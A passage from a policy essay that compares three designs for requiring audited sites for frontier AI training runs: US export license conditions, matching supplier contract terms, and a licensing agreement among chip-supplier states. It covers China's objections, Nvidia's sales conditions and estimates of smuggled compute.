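China rejects the whole approach. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the remote-access rule "a typical example of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would take necessary measures to protect its interests. China has also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, which reduces what American suppliers can demand in return for a sale.

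Those who want to keep large-scale training in monitored facilities give a different reason from these governments. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with present methods could lead to human extinction, and that even a 10 percent chance of this is unacceptable. They want the United States and China to lead a halt together, and accept that this would mean forgoing useful abilities, imposing costs on industry and giving up the American lead.

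They would probably find the audited-site proposal too weak, because it would let frontier training continue at sites that pass an audit. They argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed the rules without knowing whether the model was safe. A supporter of the proposal could reply that audited training would at least give governments a list of the largest runs and a legal way to stop one. That seems right, although it would help only if the government was willing to use that power.

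Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. For now, it does not exist for compulsory audits in the United States either, despite some signs of support. Six leading companies have endorsed external auditors in the White House Accord, and a House member plans a bill to license the operation of advanced chips. But the endorsement required no sacrifice from the companies, so it is poor evidence of what they would accept when an auditor could delay their next model.

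### Three designs

Supporters could build the regime on US export licenses, on suppliers' contracts or on national laws that several governments agree to adopt.

**One option is to use US license conditions alone.** BIS would license large chip shipments on the condition that buyers conduct training runs above the threshold only at audited sites and consent to inspections. BIS already attaches conditions to chip sales to China, so it could probably do this sooner than the alternatives, although a dispute over its authority might follow. This design would give a definition legal force abroad, and a foreign operator would have to keep its promise to receive its next delivery.

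It would not cover sites in the United States or bind foreign buyers who need no license. To include the Bergen data center, BIS would have to extend the license requirement to Norway, a friendly country, while exempting American sites. Norway could reasonably object that a rule about dangerous training should also apply inside the United States. A developer could also avoid the audit by renting chips in Texas.

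**Matching contract terms from all major suppliers.** Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the other leading suppliers would put the same undertaking into every sale, including sales within the United States. If foundries joined, the terms could also cover companies that design their own chips. The suppliers would have to use identical wording and set the same consequence for a breach, or buyers could choose the supplier with the weakest terms.

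Nvidia has recently shown that it can impose terms on cloud companies. In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was requiring cloud companies signing new contracts to make at least 51 percent of their sales to non-Chinese customers. TechRadar reported that Nvidia has cut the number of Asian companies authorized to buy its AI chips by more than half this year. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the sales condition. Its sales staff reportedly passed it on by word of mouth, so an auditor would have no written condition to enforce.

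The condition also shows how a simple contract term can fail to achieve its purpose. A cloud company with $2 billion in yearly revenue that rents H100s at an assumed $2 an hour could sell $980 million of computing power to Chinese customers and still comply. That would pay for about 56,000 H100s running all year, more than the 32,500 that the illustrative run needs for three months. A term about frontier training would have to limit the training run itself or specify where it takes place.

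Suppliers can cut off a customer quickly, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, but they lose revenue each time. They may also be too close to their customers. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The episode suggests that an outside agency should have the right to enforce the contracts, though it does not prove that Nvidia ignored diversion. Competing suppliers that agree to refuse certain customers could also face legal challenges under competition law, unless the government authorizes or requires the arrangement.

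**An agreement among supplier states, with domestic licensing.** The United States, Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which together provide most of the designs, factories, equipment and memory for advanced chips, would agree on one threshold and one audit standard. Each would require a license for frontier training in its own territory and would supply large numbers of chips only to countries with equivalent rules. The license would apply to the training itself, so it would cover training on Google's TPUs, secondhand chips and machines already in use. An undertaking would still be useful in countries outside the agreement and would pass the duties on to later buyers.

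This would put an American developer and a Norwegian one under the same kind of rule and give inspectors a right of entry that does not depend on the operator's next purchase. It would require a new law in each country and a common position among governments that may disagree about which models are dangerous. Current pressure on allies has a narrower aim. Global News mentions proposals in the US Senate to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

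| Premise | US license conditions | Matching contracts | Supplier states with domestic licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers control the chips | Helps only with new, licensed exports | Repairs it for new chips if every major supplier joins | Repairs it in member states, including for installed chips |
| Every holder can be bound | Foreign license holders only | Reaches US buyers, but resale and in-house chips remain difficult | Repairs the domestic gap and covers in-house chips |
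| The use can be defined | BIS can write it into licenses | Needs identical wording | Gives it one legal definition and a way to update it |
| Someone finds a breach in time | Helps if the buyer and host admit inspectors | Helps through quick suspensions, but suppliers see little of the work | Repairs it at declared sites, but hidden ones remain |
| A breach costs more than it gains | Adds penalties, which are weaker abroad | Adds loss of future supply | Adds domestic penalties and power to stop a run |
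| Governments want it and hosts accept it | Closest to current policy, but treats allies unequally | Avoids a treaty but hurts suppliers' sales | Treats members equally but needs the most political support |

Only domestic licensing makes the second premise hold in the country where it matters most, but the other two designs could come first. BIS could test the wording and the inspections at a few foreign sites, and suppliers could start recording serial numbers in a common format. Avellar and Grunewald similarly see export enforcement as a way to test methods that a later international agreement might use. A trial abroad would provide less evidence about how a powerful American developer would respond to an audit that delayed its model.

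The supplier states would also have to decide whether to seek China's participation. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for about 60 illustrative runs at once. Cutting off new supplies would not remove that capacity. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped training, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An audit requirement would use up less of that lead than a halt because training could continue, but long waits for auditors could still use up much of it.

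China would have little reason to accept inspections from countries that refuse to sell it chips. Supplier states might offer it chips for audited sites if it admitted inspectors, as nuclear suppliers offer reactors to countries that accept safeguards. The two purposes of undertakings would then conflict, because the United States would have to sell China some of the computing power that its present rules are meant to withhold.
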